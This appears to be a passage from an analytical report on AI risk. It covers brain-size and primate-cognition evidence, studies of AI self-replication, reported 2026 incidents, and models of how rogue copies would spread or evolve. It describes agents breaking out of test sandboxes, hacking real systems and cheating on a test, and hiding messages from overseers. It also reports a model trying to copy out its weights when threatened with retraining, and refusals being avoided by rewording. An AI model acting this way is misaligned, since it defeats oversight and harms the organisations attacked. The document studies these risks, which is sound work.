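He is more persuasive about benefits. An AI that could help someone design a deadly virus might also help create a vaccine against all such viruses, and a ban could prevent both. Car accidents kill more than a million people a year, and he expects self-driving vehicles to reduce those deaths by 80% to 90%. But self-driving cars do not require AGI, so a government could ban AGI and still have them. The vaccine is a better example, though defenders would have to make it and deliver it to billions of people,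 while an attacker needs only one virus.

### How their predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades of gradual change is less than two years old, so it is too early to judge. Their doubts about reliability have held up well. The tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete alone 80% of the time are only about a tenth as long as those it can complete half the time. The AI-run shop in San Francisco lost money, which also fits their view that running a business takes more than doing well on tests.

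Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments no longer holds, at least in mathematics. They and Kaplan point out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a good exam result is little evidence of whether an AI can do the job. But in mathematics AI now does the job itself, proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that mathematics is unusual, because a computer can check a proof, and the proof can be useful without institutions such as hospitals having to reorganise first.

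The evidence from AI research is mixed. Quartz reports that Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code each day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that Claude was writing more than 80% of it. Yet in a company survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI had increased their output only fourfold. The gap suggests other parts of the work were still slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Even so, a fourfold increase is hardly gradual, and Anthropic has since said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

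Kaplan's claims about control have held up less well. The day after news broke of the OpenAI agents' attack, he took it as proof that AI only does what people tell it to do, because the program had finished its assigned task and reported the results. By September, Amodei was describing the agents attacking targets without instructions to do so. Kaplan also says people can now follow an AI's reasoning by reading the notes it displays as it works, but Altman, whose company makes one of the systems in question, says developers still need to get better at understanding what a model is doing.

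Kaplan's view has more support on computer security. He predicted that an AI that finds thousands of software flaws could also help repair them quickly. Constantin reports that Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A rich AI company with its own frontier models can do this far more easily than a small hospital, which may run old software for years.

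Resilience therefore takes time, and the time society has depends on how fast AI improves. A government could accept all of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies and still want Amodei's speed limit, so that hospitals and power companies could repair their systems before more capable attackers appeared. It would then have to deal with the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A waiting period that bound only the most advanced developers would partly meet this objection, because it would slow the leaders and let smaller companies catch up.

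## Whether primate-level intelligence is where the danger begins

Amodei thinks the danger begins when AI agents can take over much of the internet. According to the timing argument, it begins earlier, when AI is as intelligent as a monkey or an ape, because the evolutionary step from apes to humans was short. Scientists disagree about why that step made humans so powerful, and their explanations have different implications for AI.

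### Counting neurons

Elephants and whales have much larger brains than people, so brain size alone cannot explain what people can do. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) argues that the number of neurons matters more. She told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, that she counts cells by turning a brain into a soup, staining the nuclei and counting them under a microscope. Every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells.

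Primates fit unusually many neurons into a small space. A capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in a brain of 52 grams, while a capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion in a brain of 75 grams. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another weighs about 35 times as much, but a primate brain weighs only 11 times as much. If this primate pattern holds, a brain of 1.5 kilograms should contain about 93 billion neurons. The human brain has 86 billion, which is close to what we would expect of an enlarged monkey brain.

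The table below gives neuron counts in billions. The whole-brain figures for apes are predictions from Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). The cortical figures for apes come from Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). The elephant figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). The cerebral cortex is the outer part of the brain, which handles much of perception, planning and language.

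| Species | Whole brain | Cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 16 |
| Gorilla | 33 | 9 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 | 6–7 |
| Capuchin monkey | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 |

Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have no special "engineering" module to explain how they reached the moon, only a larger brain. If enlarging an ape's brain made that much difference, enlarging an ape-level AI might do the same. Herculano-Houzel suggests that extra neurons may matter so much because neurons work in combination. Ability may therefore grow exponentially with their number, and it may jump when a brain reaches some critical size.

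Food also limited the size of apes' brains, whereas an AI company that wants a larger model can buy more chips and electricity. Modern humans have about 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain. A billion neurons use about six kilocalories a day, so the additional neurons need about 360. Herculano-Houzel thinks apes cannot easily get that much extra energy from raw food, and that human ancestors managed it by learning to cook.

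But extra neurons do not always bring much extra power. A macaque has about 6.4 billion, according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, so chimpanzees have more than four times as many. That step is proportionally bigger than the one from chimpanzees to humans, yet it gave chimpanzees nothing like human power. Neanderthals are an even better counterexample. Herculano-Houzel estimates from the size of their skulls that they had about as many neurons as people do now, yet they never farmed or built a city. Modern humans did neither for most of their history, so a large brain was not enough for reaching the moon, though it may be necessary.

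### Apes and toddlers

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better at every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but not read. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours.

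Ten of the tasks were about the physical world. In one, the experimenter hid food under a cup and then swapped the cups around. The other six were social, and tested whether the apes and children could learn from a demonstration, communicate, and work out what another person was looking at or trying to do. These are some of the average scores, as percentages of correct responses:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
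|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Following swapped cups | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Pulling in food with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Choosing the cup that rattles | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. The gap was widest when they had to copy a solution the experimenter had just shown them. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another. Children have these skills early and use them to learn the rest of what their society knows, including mathematics.

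The comparison is not entirely fair to the children, because they were toddlers and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Equal scores at those ages do not show that the two species have equal potential. The comparison may also be unfair to the apes, since humans designed and ran the tests. Herrmann and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that humans specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children did better at some physical tasks with a hidden cause, such as food rattling in a cup.

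Later studies with the same tests make "primate level" hard to locate. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 13 macaques and five baboons and found that both species did about as well as the apes on most groups of tasks. The chimpanzees were better than the macaques at spatial problems and at using a stick, which none of the monkeys managed. The macaques were better at the tasks about a person's attention and intentions, though they may have followed the experimenter's gaze by reflex.

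*The lemur baseline* extended the comparison to three kinds of lemur. Chimpanzees beat all of them on the physical tasks, but no species of lemur, monkey or ape did significantly better than the others on the social ones. The title of another study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, suggests that even birds can do well. Schmitt and colleagues warn that some tasks may be too hard to separate monkeys from apes and others too easy, so the results do not show that all these animals are equally intelligent. But they give no sign of a single level that only primates reach.

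### What culture adds

Many researchers think humans became powerful because they accumulate knowledge. A chimpanzee that discovers a better way to crack nuts may teach a few others, but most of what it learns dies with it. People can build on what earlier generations worked out. The writer Magnus Vinding (2020) calls this a "zero-to-one difference" in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Humans have symbolic language and technology that builds on itself, while chimpanzees have almost none of either, and Vinding argues that the step from zero to one can happen only once.

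A commenter on the LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Henrich describes European explorers who died because they did not know how to find or prepare the food in places where local people lived comfortably. He also describes small, isolated societies that forgot how to make complex things such as boats. The commenter adds that a physics degree would not help much in working out how to make bronze from scratch.

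Another reader goes too far in claiming that humans and chimpanzees have virtually the same individual intelligence. The children in Herrmann's study were much better than the chimpanzees at learning from a demonstration, which is an ability of individuals. Larger brains and culture probably also helped each other. People learn to cook from others, and if Herculano-Houzel is right, cooking provided the energy for more neurons.

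These accounts imply different things about AI. If the number of neurons made the difference, developers might see a sudden gain when they enlarge an ape-level system, almost whatever they train it on. If culture made the difference, AI trained on human writing has already received most of the benefit, because it did not have to invent language or arithmetic. One of the LessWrong commenters doubts that anyone could have made a language model do much in 1950, even with today's computers and programs, because there was no internet to train it on. On the cultural account, AI should improve quickly while it learns what people already know and more slowly when it has to discover things for itself.

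AI progress in mathematics has not slowed at that point so far, but computers can check proofs, and most other fields have no similar automatic check. AI has also proved new theorems, so training on human writing does not limit an AI to what humans have written.

AI could leave people far behind by accumulating knowledge faster, even if Vinding is right that the step from no culture to culture can happen only once. Another commenter imagines waking for one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. After a few of those days, the sleeper could no longer keep up. AI systems could gain a similar advantage over people if they worked quickly and each copy could use what the others had learned. They would also need to retain what they learn, and poor retention was a serious weakness of GPT-5 in 2025.

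On the cultural account, an escaped AI would also be more dangerous than its raw problem-solving ability suggests, provided it could understand and use what it found on the internet. An ape in a forest has only what it and its group know, but an AI of similar ability could look up how to rent a server.

### Whether AI would repeat the jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines the argument that AI will make a sudden leap because humans did. Humans are vastly more successful than other hominids, though little evolutionary time separates them. AI Impacts is not convinced that this makes a similar leap in AI likely.

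The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives one reason for doubt, which readers debate in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*. Evolution does not plan ahead, so it could leave a useful ability undeveloped for millions of years if the early stages did not help animals survive. Once the ability began to help, progress could be very fast. AI developers look for useful abilities on purpose, so they should find the easy improvements sooner and make smoother progress. A critic replies that developers can be short-sighted too, and may take a long time to notice a simple but very useful change.

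The critic's point is a reason to watch for sudden gains, but not to expect them at ape-level intelligence in particular. Developers could overlook a simple improvement when their models are as capable as insects or when those models are better than most scientists.

### Intelligence is not a ladder

Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objects to the idea that intelligence has levels. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, which nobody has a scientific way to do. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly thinks intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately, so he regards "smarter than humans" as meaningless, and "as smart as a monkey" would be meaningless for the same reason.

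The evidence from animals supports much of this. Chimpanzees did better than children at using a stick but much worse at copying. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, rejects the idea that large-brained primates are uniformly more intelligent than other mammals.

Kelly also argues that no machine can be best at everything, because engineers always have to trade one strength for another. This argument has held up less well. The same general-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, each better than the specialised programs of 2017 did. Trade-offs must exist somewhere, but they have not stopped one system from becoming very good at many things.

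AI could be dangerous even if intelligence has no single scale, because a system needs only the abilities that a particular harm requires. Serge Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, agrees that people should not grade AI on a human scale, but finds this worrying. He expects advanced systems to form their own aims and move further and further from human values, and comparing their test scores with those of humans would not reveal this.

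Kelly's best argument is against "thinkism", his word for the belief that progress requires only more thinking. Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and reflecting, because that takes experiments, and cells grow at their own pace. The need for experiments would slow an AI trying to design a new disease. It would slow one trying to break into computers much less, because experiments on software give immediate results.

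### Cleverer animals do not always win

People often explain the danger of AI by saying that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that this is a single example and considers others. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards kill them. There seems to be no general rule that the cleverest animal in a place controls it or is safe from the rest.

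Intelligence can even be useless in some conflicts. Suppose two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly cannot turn the wheel will beat a clever opponent, who has to swerve to stay alive. Real conflicts are often like this, with both sides losing if neither gives way. They are less like chess, where the better thinker usually wins.

Humans dominate other animals, so some difference between them must matter a great deal. The commenters suggest language, cooperation in large groups, better weapons, and shelter with stored food. One thinks the decisive difference between AI and people could be that an AI need not die and can copy itself. A program can have that advantage at any level of intelligence, since even computer viruses, which have no intelligence, copy themselves.

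Apes' intelligence does not enable them to defeat people, so to do so an ape-level AI would need an advantage that apes lack, such as rapid copying, and that people could not counter.

### How AI compares with animals

AI passed all nonhuman primates in language and mathematics long ago. The comparison is less one-sided for physical tasks, which monkeys and apes are good at.

The Animal-AI Environment tests some of these abilities directly. It is a simulated arena where AI agents look for food in tasks adapted from animal experiments. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris et al., 2022) compares 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI agents on some of these tasks. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, and both did badly at using tools. The children were much better at going around obstacles and at finding food that had moved out of sight.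 The agents came from a 2019 competition and were far less capable than current models, so their scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

Robots already do useful work in factories, but factories are much more predictable than forests. Until researchers test apes and current AI systems on the same physical tasks, it would be rash to say that AI has matched apes' physical ability or that it is far from doing so.

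This uncertainty matters little for an escape onto the internet, because a program does not need hands to rent a server or send an email. Its physical limits would matter more if it had to keep power stations and chip factories running without people. If it could not do that, it would not survive for long after harming the people it depended on.

### A threshold for each ability

If primate-level intelligence means reasoning with words and numbers as well as a monkey does, AI reached it years ago. Companies can still switch their models off, so the deadline has passed without the consequence the timing argument predicts.

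Someone who defends the primate threshold could answer that current AI is still below a monkey in the way that matters. A wild monkey looks after itself for years, whereas the AI that ran a shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent within months. This is a reasonable reply, but anyone who makes it is saying that the danger begins when an AI can support itself, rather than when it reaches a general level of intelligence. An AI might learn to support itself long before or long after it could do everything else a monkey can.

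The argument is stronger if it names the abilities directly. Humanity would have to decide before AI systems can obtain money and computing power without help, copy themselves and avoid deletion, and improve the copies without their original developers. Researchers can test for each of these abilities separately, which they cannot do for "primate-level intelligence". They would also have to test the abilities together, because an AI that can copy itself but cannot pay for a server would soon run out of computers to run on.

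Under this version, governments would watch for these abilities rather than wait for AI to equal a monkey in every respect. A program with no body might acquire all of them before any robot can climb a tree.

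## Whether AI can copy itself across the internet and survive there

An AI has to run on computers that somebody owns and pays to power. Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains such computers and runs working copies of itself on them without human help. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat in 2024. AI is much better at some parts of autonomous replication than at others.

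### What an escaped AI would need

An escaped AI would need a copy of its own weights. An open-weight model can download them like anyone else. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a closed model such as Claude runs on guarded servers and normally cannot read its own weights. Such a model would have to break into its developer's storage, or someone would have to leak or steal the weights.

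The AI would also need computers with powerful chips. It could rent them, which takes money and often proof of identity, or it could break into other people's machines. Renting is cheap for a small model. Air and colleagues put the price at $1 to $2 an hour for the single chip needed to run a model with 27 billion parameters, and $5 to $8 an hour for the two faster chips needed to run one with 122 billion.

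It would then have to get a copy working. The larger model's files take up about 119 gigabytes, and the new computer needs the right software to run them. After that, the copy would have to keep running while the machine's owner, a cloud company or the police tried to remove it.

### Tests of the separate steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, to measure these abilities under controlled conditions. In one task a model has to pass financial companies' identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

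The leading models of 2025 did best at obtaining money and computers. They struggled to install themselves and to keep their access afterwards. All the tasks were simplified, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

A model that usually succeeds at each step may still rarely complete all of them. If an AI has a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps, it completes all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). However, an AI that fails can often try again. Air and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

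Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, judged how well 19 studies supported various fears about AI. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies they had on it pointed in opposite directions. Their assessment covers only models released up to mid-2025. They also say the evidence may never be very good, because testing whether an AI could survive in the real world would require releasing one there, which no responsible researcher would do.

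In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that people would lose control of an AI only if it could combine several abilities over a long period in the real world, which AI systems could not yet do. Three months later, Air and colleagues showed that models could combine some of these abilities.

### Tests that joined the steps together

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai began testing self-replication in 2024 and later reported that an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts. The team had given the model direct access to the destination computer, so the result showed that the model could install a copy but not that it could get access to a computer on its own.

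Air and colleagues of the research group Palisade removed that help. They told each model to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model doing the work | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
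| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 58% | 33% |

Claude could already break into these servers easily in 2025. Most of the later progress was in moving the files and getting the copy to run, the steps where the UK institute had found models weakest. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, but GPT-5.4 did in 33% of runs.

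Only the Qwen models, which are Chinese and open-weight, copied themselves. Claude and GPT could not reach their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen. A strong closed model that escaped might do the same, spreading a weaker open model to other people's computers rather than copies of itself.

Copies could also make further copies. In one experiment, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In a separate set of trials with the largest Qwen, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The model refused to continue in 78% of the runs at the third step.

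These results are strong evidence that current models can install working copies of themselves. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could spread across the internet, because Air and colleagues built the target servers themselves. Each server had suitable chips, one simple flaw and login details stored where real companies rarely leave them, and none had defences. The researchers think the biggest obstacle would probably be finding a real server that is both vulnerable and powerful enough, but they told the models which server to attack.

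An AI that can copy itself may not be inclined to. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no model attempt it spontaneously in its tests. Other researchers have induced attempts by putting models under pressure. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents saying its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. They also cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when their work put them under pressure.

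A criminal could order an AI to replicate. Qwen did not refuse consistently, and Air and colleagues could often avoid a refusal by describing the task differently.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, several models broke into real computer systems while their developers or outside testers were measuring their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. In May, some began leaving one another messages in a program that stored software packages, and others used the same program to reach the internet.

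OpenAI rebuilt the program on 8 July after an outage, which erased the messages, but the agents had found a new way to leave them by the end of that day. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to look for answers to a hacking test. About 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any of the test's tasks, and they spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

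OpenAI does not report that any agent copied its own weights. The agents did not need to, because OpenAI was already running them in large numbers. The company could stop them by ending the runs on its own machines, which it could not have done to copies running elsewhere.

METR had warned of something similar in its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). Based on access to the best internal models of four leading companies in February and March, it judged that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which an AI runs without permission on its developer's computers. The AI then needs no money and doesn't have to escape to other computers.

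After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped once it realised that the company was real.

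Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of these cases. It later found a fourth, from January, and then searched 481 million records without finding another as serious. At first Anthropic blamed the break-ins mainly on its testing arrangements, but in September it called the behaviour misaligned because the models had explained away clear evidence that the systems were real. It also found that each model had acted alone, kept to its assigned task and not tried to hide what it had done.

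The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. The model was again Claude Mythos 5, and this time the testers had given it internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service after a testing company mistakenly left internet access open, according to Cybersecurity Docket's *Meta*. In September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

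As far as the developers have disclosed, no model copied itself to an outside computer in these incidents. The models were trying to pass a test, and a second copy would not have helped. The break-ins still matter for replication because they show that AI can get into real systems, including through previously unknown flaws. Air and colleagues had demonstrated such break-ins only on servers they had prepared.

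Mythos 5 also had to cope without money. It needed a phone number to open an email account, and it tried several ways of getting the funds for one, all of which failed. It eventually found a free email service that did not ask for a number. The models in RepliBench did well at obtaining money in simplified tasks, so Mythos 5's failure shows how much those tasks may leave out.

### How fast the copies would multiply

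Suppose that each copy founds new ones at a rate *b* per day, and that people shut copies down at a rate *d*. If there are *N*₀ copies at the start, the expected number after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × exp((*b* − *d*)*t*)

The following figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate. If *b* is 0.10, each copy creates another about every ten days. If *d* is 0.05, each copy survives for 20 days on average, long enough to create two others. The number of copies then doubles about every 14 days, and one copy becomes 1,000 in about 138 days. If people find copies faster, so that *d* is 0.12, on average each copy lasts just over eight days and creates only 0.83 others, so the copies eventually die out.

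The copies would die out slowly, however. At these rates, 1,000 copies would take about 345 days to fall to one. If the authorities could raise *d* to 0.30, so that a copy lasted little more than three days, this would take about 35 days. A late response therefore has to remove copies much faster than an early one to finish in the same time.

Luck matters a great deal while there are few copies. In the standard version of this model, foundings and shutdowns happen at random, so even when *b* is larger than *d*, a single copy's descendants eventually disappear with probability *d*/*b*. With the first pair of rates, that is 50%. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all their descendants disappear is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. One failed escape would therefore be weak evidence that the next would fail too.

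The value of *b* depends mainly on how often a copy finds another suitable computer. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes, and a population that doubled every hour would pass a million in 20 hours. But the researchers supplied suitable computers. Most computers on the internet do not have the necessary chips, and copies would use up the easiest targets first.

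### Money, chips and detection

At the prices Air and colleagues give, a copy of the smallest model that succeeded would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to pay for its hardware. A thousand copies would have to earn $9 million to $18 million a year.

That is possible for a criminal business, but the copies would all have the same skills and compete for the same work or victims. Each additional copy would therefore tend to earn less, until new ones could no longer pay for themselves. This is one reason to expect the levelling-off that the forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* predicts. The AI would have to find a new source of income to grow beyond that point.

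An AI doesn't have to pay for computers it steals, but their owners may try to take them back. Servers with suitable chips are expensive and usually in use, so a copy that takes one over is likely to slow the owner's work. Air and colleagues point out that the two smaller Qwen models could also run on the best consumer graphics cards. That would greatly increase the number of possible hosts, though people who buy these cards also tend to notice poor performance, such as when playing games.

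Hardware limits the most capable models most. Air and colleagues say that a rogue frontier model might need specialised equipment and many more chips, and would first have to obtain its own weights. So for now, the AI that could spread most easily is not the one that could do the most damage. The difference in capability will shrink if small models keep improving as quickly as they have. The Qwen model that runs on one chip already did as well as GPT-5.4 on this test.

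Experts disagree about whether anyone would notice an AI spreading this way. Hintze thinks people could easily detect the covert spread of a current large model, because such a model needs so much computing power. Air and colleagues agree that a copy leaves signs, such as large file transfers and busy chips, but add that AI companies produce the same signs every day. They cite a security company's finding that organisations typically take ten days to detect an intruder. In the illustrative model, if each copy survived for exactly ten days, the number of copies would stay the same when each made one new copy every ten days, and would grow when they made copies any faster.

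The incidents of 2026 suggest that people often miss activity they could have detected. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' messages and internet use in late May, but the company did not understand their importance until its security alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI was not running its existing system for monitoring the agents' reasoning on those tests, and it later found that the system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic did not find its own incident from January until August.

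Automatic defences did better in one case. The public registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious package removed it after about an hour, although 15 systems had already run it. An AI that copied itself would face many such defences at once, and would have to get past them again on every new machine.

### Whether an escape would be a point of no return

Governments could not delete every file of a widely shared model, but a file does nothing until a person or program runs it on suitable hardware. Governments would have to control the number of running copies. They might keep that number low for years without ever reaching zero, as public health services do with diseases they cannot eradicate.

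In *We might be dropping the ball*, the point of no return comes only when an AI can also adapt to avoid detection and shutdown, and no published experiment comes close to that. The copies that Air and colleagues produced ran on machines where nobody was trying to remove them. Hintze argues that exact copies of a model's weights cannot evolve, because natural selection has no differences to act on. The copies could still change their behaviour within the limits of what the model already knows, for example by moving to another country's servers when one cloud company closes their accounts.

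Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world. He considered only measures that the country could take alone, at short notice, and that would have effects worldwide. One was to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics. The other two were to shut down the global internet and to send a specialised AI to fight the rogue one.

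Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) argues that an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and a second AI sent to hunt the first would all be unreliable ways to stop an AI that had spread across the internet, and that all could do enormous damage. A pulse strong enough to destroy the AI's computers would also destroy those in hospitals and power stations. Shutting down the internet would stop copies from spreading but would not stop a program already running on a private machine. An AI that hunted another across the world's networks would need much the same abilities as its target, and people would have to be sure they could control it. Bill Joy had a similar worry about artificial immune systems in 2000.

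Vermeer's findings support the argument for acting early, but they do not show that every escape would be irreversible. He left out the local measures people would try first. Cloud companies can close accounts, banks can freeze payments, and the owners of infected machines can wipe them and fix the flaw. Each of these makes copies disappear faster, and in the growth model people win once copies disappear faster than they appear. People would need the extreme options only if these measures had failed.

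The ordinary measures depend on people knowing what they are dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials advising the president after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. Identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. A government that mistook the copies for a foreign attack might retaliate against a country whose help it needed to remove them.

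AI companies have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but had dropped it from that list by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category for further research, where it no longer affects whether the company may release a model. A company could defend this by saying that replication is harmless unless the model can also do damage, and that it tests for that ability separately. This defence is reasonable for a closed model on well-guarded servers, but weaker for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot add safeguards to copies already running on other people's machines.

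## Whether the copies would evolve out of human control

An escaped AI that made only exact copies of itself could become more numerous but no more capable. The timing argument depends on the assumption that the copies would also vary, compete and improve until they no longer needed AI companies to progress. Samuel Butler had a similar worry in 1863, though in his version people selected the machines.

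### What natural selection requires

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some kinds of individual must leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires genes or cells, so programs could meet them.

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI will evolve out of human control because users want different things from it, developers base new systems on old ones, and people copy whatever works best. He compares this to the history of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as its rival, Chrome.

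Exact copies of an escaped AI would not meet the first condition, because they would not vary. Living things vary because they cannot copy their DNA perfectly, but a computer can check a copied file and try again if it finds a mistake. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that most computer viruses multiply without any source of variation, and *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) describes viruses and worms as incapable of evolution even though they copy themselves. Modern AI does not naturally have heritable variation either, according to *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026).

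### How copies could come to differ

An AI could make its copies differ by changing their weights. Hintze tested this with tiny language models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. In some experiments, each model produced the code for training its successor. Later generations inherited the errors in that code, and selection improved the models. But in the simplest version, every error made the code fail, because almost any random change to a program breaks it. Populations evolved by altering the weights directly did worse. They broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled.

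Selection also tends to lower the rate of copying errors, since most errors are harmful. Animals cannot reduce their error rate to zero, but a language model can, and its evolution then stops. An AI able to plan might choose exact copying. MIRI argues that such an AI would resist any change to its goal, and a copy with altered weights might have a different goal.

Changing the text and software around a model's weights takes far fewer resources than changing the weights themselves. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) list things an AI agent could pass on in this way, including its written instructions, stored memories, tools and adapters (small add-on files that adjust a model's behaviour).

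In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) made written instructions evolve. Each market had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents received a hard arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent and gave it a reworded copy of a highly profitable survivor's instructions.

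In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also did less working out. The market did not reward wrong answers, and the agents were not gaming its rules, since the researchers never told them the rules or their results. When the researchers instead removed agents at random, accuracy rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, so rewording alone does not explain the fall.

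This experiment met all of Lewontin's conditions without changing the model's weights. But new instructions can only bring out or suppress abilities a model already has, and the researchers' software did all the copying.

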